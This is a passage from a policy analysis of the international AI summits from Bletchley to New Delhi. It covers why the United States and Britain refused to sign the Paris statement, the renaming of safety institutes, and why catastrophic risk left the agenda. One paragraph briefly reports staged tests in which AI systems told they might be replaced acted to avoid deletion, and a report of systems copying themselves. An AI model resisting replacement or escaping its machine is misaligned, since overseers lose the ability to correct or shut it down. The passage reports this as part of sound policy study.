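Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the plainest official account of the American position a year later. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he told delegates in New Delhi that Vance had tried to turn the conversation in Paris "from safety to opportunity". He complained of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", which he thought became excuses for bureaucracy and central control, and said,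 "We totally reject global governance of AI."

His remarks match all the objections reporters had attributed to the Americans in Paris. They also suggest that he saw climate and equity as part of the same problem as safety. But he did not say this was why his country had refused to sign. The United States also signed the New Delhi declaration, so an objection to global governance had not ruled out every joint text.

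### American policy before and after the speech

The order of 20 January 2025 also revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) shows that Trump reported the revocation to Congress in March under two laws on emergency powers, presumably because Biden's order had relied partly on such powers.

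Three days later, Trump replaced it with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Vance's third point in Paris was therefore already official policy. The order's aim, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, was to "sustain and enhance" American "dominance" in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order also gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, which Vance told the summit would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

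The American AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, survived the revocation, but CSIS heard widespread rumours in Paris that it would soon drop the word "safety" from its name. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he also told the centre to work with companies on testing their models, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The centre would still look for some of the dangerous capabilities that had worried governments at Bletchley, but now in the name of American security and innovation.

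The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 policy actions under three headings, which Kratsios summarized in New Delhi as innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. The plan titles the third "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" and addresses frontier risks there. It acknowledges that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyber-attacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that the renamed centre work with developers to test frontier models for these risks. It also recommends that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, so that nobody can easily order the parts of a dangerous virus.

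The administration had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in February, but by July it had published a plan to test models for some of the same dangers that ministers had described in Seoul. The plan is far more specific about weapons than the Paris statement, which does not mention them. The administration did not use the language of catastrophe or plan to agree with other governments on how much risk was too much.

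It is less clear whether the plan addresses loss of control. In it, the White House admits that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and asks for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Its stated reason is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. An official worried about a system that resists shutdown might fund much the same research, perhaps with more urgency.

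The plan also supports the reading that the administration objected more to the social side of AI safety than to testing dangerous models. It recommends removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Paris statement had dealt mostly with similar subjects. The administration remained concerned mainly with those risks discussed by governments since 2023 that involve an enemy or a weapon.

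### Arguments for and against the speech

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the speech the same day in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. It described Biden's policy as "fundamentally fear-based" and argued that anti-innovation groups had used the earlier summits to try to slow or even pause AI. Some people did want a pause, and a roundtable at Bletchley had raised the idea. But the governments there never agreed to one, and their Declaration recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

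R Street's argument about competition is harder to answer. R Street holds that Europe's many layers of digital rules have discouraged investment, and that if democracies hobble their own companies, autocratic states will fill the gap and use AI for repression. On this view, speed protects liberty, privacy and free speech, so a government that slows its developers down is also taking a risk. The argument is convincing for surveillance and censorship, where who builds the system matters a great deal, but less so for engineered viruses. A model that can help a terrorist make one is dangerous whether it comes from California or Hangzhou, and a faster race leaves less time to test it.

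The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, was pleased for more practical reasons. Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and said AI was already helping smaller companies to grow. He worried most about states such as Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia, which were considering European-style laws. He wanted Congress to set a single national strategy before American companies faced a patchwork of rules. But he also said the Chamber supported a "risk-based approach" that relied mostly on existing law, which is milder than anything Vance said about risk.

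Richards thought other countries were coming round, and pointed out that the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute. The change of name is weak evidence, since the institute was still studying weapons and cyber-attacks.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the speech. In the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit*, John Tasioulas and his colleagues called the summits' shift away from existential threats "welcome" and thought the statement reflected common concerns about human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. They objected that the United States and the United Kingdom had not signed it. They agreed with Vance that the summits had paid too much attention to extinction, but they wanted governments to address harms that he was even less interested in regulating.

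Computer Weekly reported fears that his emphasis on deregulation would start a "race to the bottom", in which countries compete for investment by weakening their rules. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, was not surprised by the American refusal. She said the administration's version of free speech "blacklists" terms like "inclusive" and "sustainable".

Others still thought that AI might escape human control, a danger Vance had left out. Adamson and Madhani report that Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander in charge of modernizing the alliance's forces, warned that people would "lose control of everything" unless they learned to control AI. He was talking about what would be necessary "one day", so he may not have been thinking of the next few years.

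The European leaders who replied to Vance argued that AI needs public trust, but they did not defend the safety agenda of 2023 either. Ursula von der Leyen, who spoke straight after him, promised to cut red tape but said that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe". Macron told the closing session that he too wanted less red tape, but that without some regulation people would not trust AI and might reject it. Vance had left after his own speech and heard neither of them. A year later in New Delhi, Kratsios named trust as one of the two main obstacles to AI adoption in America, and said that policies to protect the public interest were "necessary to earn the public's trust".

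## Why did the United Kingdom refuse to sign?

Britain had started the summits, so its refusal to sign the Paris statement was in some ways more surprising than America's. Downing Street confirmed the decision on the afternoon of 11 February 2025, a few hours after JD Vance's speech. Vance had dismissed safety as a theme, but the British government complained that the statement did too little about security.

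### The official explanation

A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), the fullest account that day. He said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the government still agreed with much of the text.

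Both complaints were accurate, since the statement was vague about governance and left out the gravest dangers. Others made similar criticisms. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Sky News that the only plan for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless" (Carroll, 2025, *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*). Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of the earlier summits.

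These faults do not clearly explain why Britain refused to sign. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had drafted, was no clearer about who should do what. At the Seoul summit, Canada, Japan and Australia had accepted the same language on severe risks as Britain, and all three signed in Paris. Marcus's colleague Michael Birtwistle told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with.

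Ministers added little detail in the following months. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). That sounds like an objection to something in the text, whereas Downing Street had objected to what was missing. When a member of the Lords then asked in writing whether the government would suggest any amendments, Vallance, the science minister, repeated the two complaints, suggested none and called Britain an "active and eager participant" in future summits (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

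In April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked Vallance which words the government had wanted removed. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records that he offered to write to her with "the precise details". In July the minister for gambling and heritage, Twycross (2025), replied by letter to another peer's question about the refusal, repeating the original two complaints almost word for word. Kramer's question about removing words did not quite fit a complaint about omissions, but none of these answers includes a sentence that Britain had wanted to add, either.

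### Was Britain following Washington?

The order of events is the main reason to suspect that Britain was following the United States. In January a Treasury minister wrote in a UK government letter that Britain was "set to play a key role" in Paris. By Monday 10 February the American objections to the text were public. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico that day that Britain was still negotiating, and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. By Tuesday lunchtime there had been reports that Britain would not sign after the Americans had raised concerns, according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025).

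Downing Street's claim that day not to know the American reasons is therefore hard to take literally. Starmer's spokesperson may have meant only that the US government had not officially explained them to the UK.

Britain also had a motive to stay on good terms with the United States. The BBC pointed out that President Trump had just decided to impose steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect Britain, and that the government did not plan to retaliate immediately. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data could not tell whether the government objected to any part of the statement or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Unlike Tennison, UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, approved of the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with "our US partners".

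The government repeatedly denied that it was following the United States. "This isn't about the US," the Downing Street spokesman said. The next morning Sky News asked Alex Norris, the communities minister, whether Britain had sided with the new administration. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best for British people'* (2025) quotes him as replying, "that's not how we make decisions". An unnamed government source also denied that Britain was currying favour, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. These denials are weak evidence on their own, since a government that was following Washington would probably have denied it too.

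The agreements Britain did sign in Paris are better evidence. Ministers pointed to two, one on sustainability and one on cybersecurity. The first was presumably the coalition for sustainable AI, because the Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* lists the United Kingdom as a participant. The second seems to have been the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed.

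"Sustainable" was reportedly one of the words that put the Americans off, so if Britain had wanted to match the American position on every point, it would have stayed out of an environmental coalition. But few people noticed who had joined the coalition, while the missing signatures on the main statement made headlines. Britain could have refused to sign to please Washington and still joined the coalition with little consequence.

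Britain's stated objection also differs from the American ones. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls a Times report that the United States had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. If that report was right, Britain complained that the statement neglected serious dangers after the United States had tried to keep the most extreme of them out of it. CSIS concluded that the two countries had refused "for very different reasons", though its evidence for the British reason was the government's own statement.

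The strongest evidence of American influence concerns a different decision, the delay of Labour's AI bill. Labour's 2024 election manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and in November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year. One aim was to make companies keep their voluntary promises to let governments test frontier models before release. In February 2025, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer, to try to please the Trump administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*). Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said her committee had asked Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. Kyle's department replied that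 it was still refining its proposals.

The American refusal to sign in Paris probably at least made refusing more attractive to the British government, given the timing, the delayed bill and the lack of any specific British demand. This evidence does not prove that the American decision caused the British one.

### Labour's plan for growth

Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke of the University of Manchester find the American explanation too convenient. In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, they trace the refusal to Labour's own preoccupation with economic growth. They argue that British governments have swung between reducing AI's risks and maximizing the growth it might bring. In their account, caution peaked at Bletchley under Rishi Sunak, and Starmer had turned back towards growth before Trump returned to office.

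Their main evidence is the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Starmer's government commissioned it within days of winning the July 2024 election, four months before Trump was elected. Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak, wrote it. The government published its response on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration. In that response, Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and promised to make Britain "an AI superpower" (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025).

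The government agreed to increase the country's public computing capacity for AI at least twentyfold by 2030. It would create AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get better access to power and help with planning permission. The first would be at Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, where a data centre would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. The government also planned a National Data Library to give researchers and companies access to public data, and a new unit to support British companies at the frontier of AI. Critch and Luke note that the plan treats light regulation as a "source of strength" that gives Britain an advantage over stricter countries.

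In the plan, published by the UK government, Clifford still listed global leadership on AI safety among the "crucial prerequisites" without which the plan's ambition "would not be credible". Ministers agreed to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and said they intended to put it on a statutory footing, which would make the institute harder for a later government to abolish. They also promised to consult on a law to protect people from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models.

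The plan helps explain why Starmer's government was wary of regulation in general, but it does not fully explain the refusal in Paris. The statement had no binding rules, so signing it would not have delayed any data centres. UKAI did worry about balancing environmental responsibility with the industry's need for energy, yet Britain joined the sustainability coalition. Refusing could help growth mainly by impressing investors or Washington. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested something similar, writing that the refusal might be more about "signals to both the market and trade partners" than a major change of policy. On that reading, the American and domestic explanations are hard to separate, because much of the investment Britain wanted was American. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing that investment may have held up the AI bill even in 2024.

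### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The team would study, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

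How much the institute gave up is debatable. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination in AI systems. The government was still working on bias but no longer wanted the public to associate the subject with the institute.

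The subjects the government ruled out for the institute also suggest that it was addressing Americans. Few people in Britain thought the institute's main job was to police speech, but people around Trump did associate AI safety with such things. If the institute had never concentrated on these subjects, the government had little reason to announce that it would not, unless it wanted to reassure people who thought it did.

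Britain was still concerned about loss of control, although the press release mentions only dangers from people who misuse AI. Ten days after the release, Kyle (2025) warned in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which the Paris statement had left out. Nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, he wrote, but the country "cannot afford to ignore them", and the institute would be "critical to this mission". Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes a stronger warning from Kyle, that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

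Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He praised American companies for taking security seriously but wanted to examine every country's models. This was a few weeks after DeepSeek's success, so he was probably thinking of Chinese ones. The institute still studies models before their release. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, described how it shares what it learns with regulators such as Ofcom, which oversees online safety.

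Some critics worried about the institute's new partners. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' vulnerabilities could endanger national security. The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its models could improve public services. This made the government a possible customer of a company whose models its own institute tests.

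Others doubted that anyone could separate safety from security so neatly. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, the head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against simply sorting problems into bias and content. He also worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, when it includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

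### What the refusal says about severe risks

A government that no longer worried about engineered viruses or runaway AI could easily have signed a statement that left them out. If the official explanation was sincere, Britain refused because it wanted the statement to cover serious dangers more fully. If it was a pretext, the refusal shows how much Britain valued good relations with Washington or with investors, but is little evidence of how dangerous ministers thought AI was. The choice of pretext would still suggest that they considered national security a respectable reason to object.

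Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility as a world leader for safe, ethical and trustworthy AI innovation". His main concern was AI-generated misinformation, the one danger the Paris signatories had promised to keep working on. He therefore had more reason to regret the refusal than someone worried mainly about biological weapons.

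The lack of an AI bill is better evidence that Britain's commitment had weakened. In July 2025 Twycross still wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". That November the government told the Lords that it could not confirm when a bill would appear, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Peers were still calling for one in June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*. Without such a law, a company could legally break its promise to let the institute test its model before release.

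## Why did catastrophic risk lose its place on the agenda?

Catastrophic risk was the main subject of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but the Paris statement fifteen months later did not mention it. Commentators have blamed Donald Trump's election, French industrial policy, the longer guest list, the race with China and the fading of a panic about ChatGPT. France had chosen the main themes for Paris by the summer of 2024, so later events such as Trump's election could have affected only the details, the mood and who signed.

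### The American election

On 21 May 2024, more than five months before Trump won the presidency on 5 November, the leaders at the Seoul summit looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The United States, then under President Biden, was one of the signatories.

In July, President Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, explained the new name on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". She did not want more voluntary commitments from companies, and her main goal was AI in the public interest. She also said that she did not know who would win the American election. The summit held seven months later was recognizably the one she had described.

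*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the Trump administration as a major cause of a wider retreat but traces France's change of mind to 2023. Late that year, at about the time it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act; the three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves. Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed extending the act to such models.

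In the meantime, ChatGPT had appeared, and a new French developer, Mistral, had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, who had been Macron's minister for digital affairs, warned that the act could kill the company if compliance cost too much. Much of Kraus's evidence for American influence, by contrast, dates from after the Paris summit.

The election does explain why the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. Biden's government had signed a text in Seoul with much the same language on diversity and sustainability that reportedly put off Trump's officials nine months later.

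It is less clear whether Washington also influenced what the other countries signed. If the Times was right that the Americans wanted existential risk, the environment and the United Nations kept out of the Paris statement, the French hosts still included the last two. The hosts probably did not much want to include existential risk either.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit |
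| March 2024 | A French government commission publishes its AI strategy |
| 21 May 2024 | Leaders in Seoul refer to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit" |
| July 2024 | Bouverot explains why France dropped "safety" from the name |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the American election |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| 21 January 2025 | Trump announces the Stargate investment |
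| 30 January 2025 | Date of the leaked draft of the Paris statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit |

### What each host wanted

The focus of each summit "has largely followed the host country's national priorities", according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, had led the British government's work on one of those summits, Bletchley, as Rishi Sunak's adviser.

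Sunak had presented safety as good for business. In his Royal Society speech, transcribed in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he said that if Britain became a global leader in safe AI, it would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment" to come from the technology.

South Korea wanted a broader agenda for the Seoul summit. Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, told the other leaders that he was hosting them "to expand the scope of our discussion" to innovation and inclusivity. The day before, one of his national security officials had promised a "balanced" discussion of AI's risks and positive aspects, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024).

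Yoon's government also had a national goal. His science adviser, Park Sang-wook, said the summit would help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI countries (The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*). In a later briefing, the presidential office listed the summit alongside plans for a national computing centre and for copyright and privacy rules that would not obstruct innovation.

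Hosting a summit was itself one of India's aims. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Bouverot said that holding it in a country of the Global South showed that AI was not the privilege of a few nations or corporations, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026). That message fits India's earlier role as co-chair in Paris, though Bouverot was a guest and may have been speaking out of politeness. India was also wary of burdening its industry. In March 2024 the government told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, then quickly backed down when they complained.

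France had the most to gain from a change of subject. In March 2024 the French AI Commission, co-chaired by Bouverot, warned in *AI: Our Ambition for France* that the country would lose control of its future if it did not master the technology. The commission calculated that investment in AI was twenty times higher in the United States than in France. It wanted France to become a major location for computing power, with simpler procedures for building data centres. The €109 billion that Macron announced on the eve of the summit served the same aim.

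French officials also suspected that talk of catastrophe helped American companies. Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had already given frontier risks a lower priority, partly to oppose the American and British emphasis on security. His example was a rule in Biden's executive order on AI that required American computing providers to tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The French commission regarded the rule as a way to slow down and spy on foreign developers, though Pouget noted that American developers had to report to the government too.

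The commission was not neutral on this question. Eight of its fifteen members were technology executives, according to *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*, a set of slides by Varoquaux (2024), one of the other seven members. The executives included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Yann LeCun of Meta. Cédric O was also on the commission.

Yet the French AI Commission also recommended that France use its summit to found a World AI Organization, in which governments, companies and civil society would set binding standards for AI systems and for how to audit them. This would have gone much further than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The Paris signatories created no such body, so the French government seems to have adopted the commission's doubts about extinction and its plans for investment, but not its most ambitious governance proposal.

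All four hosts wanted AI to make their countries richer or more influential. Britain expected a reputation for safety to bring investment, while France expected investors to prefer a country that sounded enthusiastic. National interest helps explain both why catastrophic risk was prominent in 2023 and why it later disappeared. This does not mean that either government was insincere about the danger.

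### The longer guest list

The jump from fewer than 30 governments at the first two summits to more than 100 in Paris made it much harder to reach consensus, according to CSIS, but helped France attract interest and investment.

Many of the newcomers had other worries. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that wherever she travelled she heard a "very loud and clear message" about access to computing power, data and practical training. She mentioned Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and the less wealthy parts of Europe. She also asked what a summit about frontier models would mean to ordinary citizens, who would rather hear how AI might detect cancer or change education. A health minister whose country had no AI industry could reasonably prefer to discuss those uses too. Pouget thought that many countries' biggest fear about AI was missing out on it.

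But the agenda had widened before more countries were invited. The Seoul Declaration, signed by the leaders of a small group of rich countries, already covered digital divides and sustainable development. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria supported the ministers' more detailed text on dangerous capabilities, so poorer countries had not prevented an agreement on frontier risk.

The addition of new participants is a better explanation for what the Paris statement includes than for what it omits. Agreement is harder among a hundred countries than among twenty-seven, but nearly half of the countries that signed in Paris were members of the European Union. Their AI Act was due to cover misuse and loss of control in the most powerful models, so they could hardly have objected in principle to a sentence about those dangers. France had also invited the new participants, so the guest list partly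 reflected the host's priorities.

### Stargate, DeepSeek and the fear of falling behind

In the three weeks before the summit, the competition in AI became much more visible. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close in ability to the leading American ones. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.

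R1 worried investors because DeepSeek had apparently trained it cheaply and on inferior chips. An influential Trump donor called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", as Kraus recounts, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, argues that major AI companies then began to oppose regulation in the name of competition with China, and that the mood spread to Europe.

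In Paris, Macron compared his investment announcement directly with Stargate. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs", according to CSIS. GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) connects the move from "safety" to "action" with European leaders' second thoughts about how their early AI laws had affected competitiveness. Even so, Justin Vaïsse of the Paris Peace Forum told the same outlet that Europe "certainly" had a right to regulate.

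Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University who attended the summit, thought the "us-versus-them" view of China was helping to drive the race. In The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*, he said that six months earlier he would have expected harms and risks to remain a big part of the discussion. He attributed the change partly to competition and partly to the politicization of the phrase "AI safety". He pointed out that Trump's first executive order on AI, in 2019, was about both competition and safety.

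The events of January came too late to explain the summit's name, its working groups or its main goal. The leaked draft of 30 January, ten days after R1 appeared, already had the title and much the same priorities as the final statement. Stargate probably influenced how Macron presented the €109 billion, but the wish to bring data centres to France was at least ten months old. The broader fear of falling behind came early enough to explain them, since it appears throughout the French commission's report of March 2024.

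Competition also does not have to push catastrophic risk off the agenda. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration despite their dispute over chips. A powerful Chinese model that anyone could download was as good a reason to find out what such models could do as it was to move faster.

### Had the danger come to look smaller?

The evidence on extreme risks does not seem to explain why governments lost interest in them. In March 2024, the French AI Commission said that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons any easier to produce than an online search did, citing an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. That was a fair summary of what was known at the time. But by January 2025, the newer experiments in the International AI Safety Report suggested the opposite, so governments that followed the evidence should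 have become more worried during the year.

The two reports were closer on cyber-attacks. The French commission saw no reason to think AI would permanently favour criminals over defenders, and the scientists were undecided.

On loss of control, the French AI Commission called the idea of an existential threat "still hypothetical" and said it could not be the "alpha and omega" of French policy. Pouget's summary, that the report largely dismissed such risks as hype, is slightly unfair, because the commission also thought the risks warranted "vigilance" and wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

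Shortly before the Paris summit, Bouverot told an interviewer that there was no evidence today of a risk that AI would escape human control. Most experts agreed with her if she meant existing models, but participants in the Bletchley roundtable had been just as relaxed about the models of 2023. The dispute was about later models, and most officials in 2025, unlike those in 2023, did not think a danger that did not yet exist was worth a summit.

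Some new findings gave more reason for concern. Shea-Blymyer told The Cipher Brief about tests by Apollo Research and Palisade Research in which AI systems, told they might be replaced, acted to avoid deletion. He also mentioned a Chinese report that some systems could copy themselves to another machine. These were staged experiments and do not show that a system could escape in practice, but they gave no reason to think the scenario less plausible than in 2023.

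The Friedrich Naumann Foundation makes a different version of the argument, that the "continued absence of a dystopian superintelligence" caused a backlash. This may be right about the public mood, but that absence is a poor reason to stop worrying. The forecasts the foundation criticizes were for 2030, and there was no agreement at Bletchley that superintelligence would arrive within fifteen months.

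The foundation also argues that rich donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had paid for much of the talk about existential risk. These donors included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Their money probably helped the idea reach ministers. But companies with an interest in lighter rules were also paying to influence governments, and neither kind of funding shows how dangerous AI is.

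Experts did not become less worried between Bletchley and Paris, and they became more worried about biological weapons. The politicians had changed more than the evidence had. Kraus describes early 2023 as the time when the world "woke up" to AI, and many people found the pace of progress frightening. By 2025 ChatGPT was familiar and no disaster had followed. Public alarm often fades this way, whether or not the danger has passed.

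### Why nothing held the agenda in place

France could drop the subject without having to persuade anyone else, because the summits had no permanent organization. According to Velasco and colleagues, governments chose the next host case by case, the host decided whom to invite and what to discuss, and there was no secretariat, or permanent office, to keep records and follow up on promises. The memo warned that under this arrangement topics can shift from year to year and a host can neglect work already under way.

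In Seoul, for example, ministers planned proposals on risk thresholds that were due before the summit in France. Although France was responsible for that summit, nobody was responsible for the thresholds. A secretariat would at least have had to list the proposals as unfinished.

The AI summits came before any treaty or institution, so they focused on frontier risk only when the host chose to. By contrast, governments agreed a convention on climate change before the annual United Nations climate conferences began, and the convention's secretariat now organizes them. A host can favour its oil companies and choose which themes to emphasize, but it cannot change the conference's subject.

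Velasco and colleagues suggested a remedy in their memo, written before the Paris summit. A core group of countries and leading companies would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI in one track, while a larger group discussed AI in the public interest in another. Possible members of the core group included China, India and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the United States and its allies. A small permanent team would preserve some institutional memory, and three successive hosts would plan together, as the countries that hold the European Union's rotating presidency do.

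This would probably not have saved the Bletchley agenda. The three hosts planning together for Paris would have been South Korea, France and India, none of which had made catastrophic risk its main subject. The core group would have included the United States, which by then had turned against talk of safety. A two-track summit might have kept frontier risk on the programme as a separate item, but it could not have made governments agree on it. Velasco and colleagues themselves wrote that the main challenge was political will rather than the choice of structure.

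The loose format also had advantages. Leaders put more effort into a meeting they can shape, and Velasco and colleagues think this helped the early summits obtain commitments. Britain could make extreme risks the main subject in 2023 because it did not have to ask a secretariat or steering committee. France used the same freedom to do the opposite. The series was so informal that it might have stopped altogether. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits and relying on the United Nations and other existing bodies.

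### Which causes can be told apart

The best-supported explanation for the change of agenda is that the summit format let the host decide, and the host was France, which had its own plans. The format and the choice of host were both in place by the spring of 2024. Trump's election explains why the United States refused to sign, and may have discouraged anyone who still hoped for stronger language on safety. R1 and Stargate made the summit more openly competitive, but the French government had chosen its themes long before.

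The public evidence is not enough to separate the influence of France's economic interests from that of its doubts about extreme risk. The same commission report expressed both, and Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, went on to organize the summit. Someone who thinks the danger is hypothetical will naturally resent rules that hold back a national champion such as Mistral, but wanting to protect Mistral is also a reason to find the danger hypothetical. It is also impossible to say how much the demands of poorer countries changed French plans, because those demands matched what France already wanted to offer.

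Earlier drafts of the Paris statement might help explain why catastrophic risk was left out, but the known drafts date only from the last two weeks before the summit. If a draft from the autumn of 2024 contained a paragraph on biological weapons or loss of control, American pressure or the events of January would become much more plausible reasons for its removal.

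## Did the retreat last after Paris?

The summits did not return to the subject of catastrophic risk after Paris. At the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, governments agreed on a text with even less about danger than the Paris statement. But the subject did come back outside the summits, and by the autumn of 2026 presidents, prime ministers, company heads and a king were warning that people might lose control of AI. Some were making promises about it.

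There was little sign of this in 2025. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Kananaskis in Canada that June and issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity*. It dealt mainly with using AI in government, helping small companies adopt it, and coping with its demand for electricity. The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement four months earlier, accepted this one.

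### The New Delhi declaration

India's summit was the largest of the four. In Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), researchers who attended put the number of visitors at 300,000 and thought the event was more like a trade show than a policy conference. According to the Indian government's magazine, *New India Samachar* (2026), the government also set a Guinness World Record there by getting 250,946 people in 24 hours to pledge to use AI responsibly.

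The final text lists endorsements from 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported 88 endorsements as the summit ended, and the Indian government later counted 91, presumably because some came in late.

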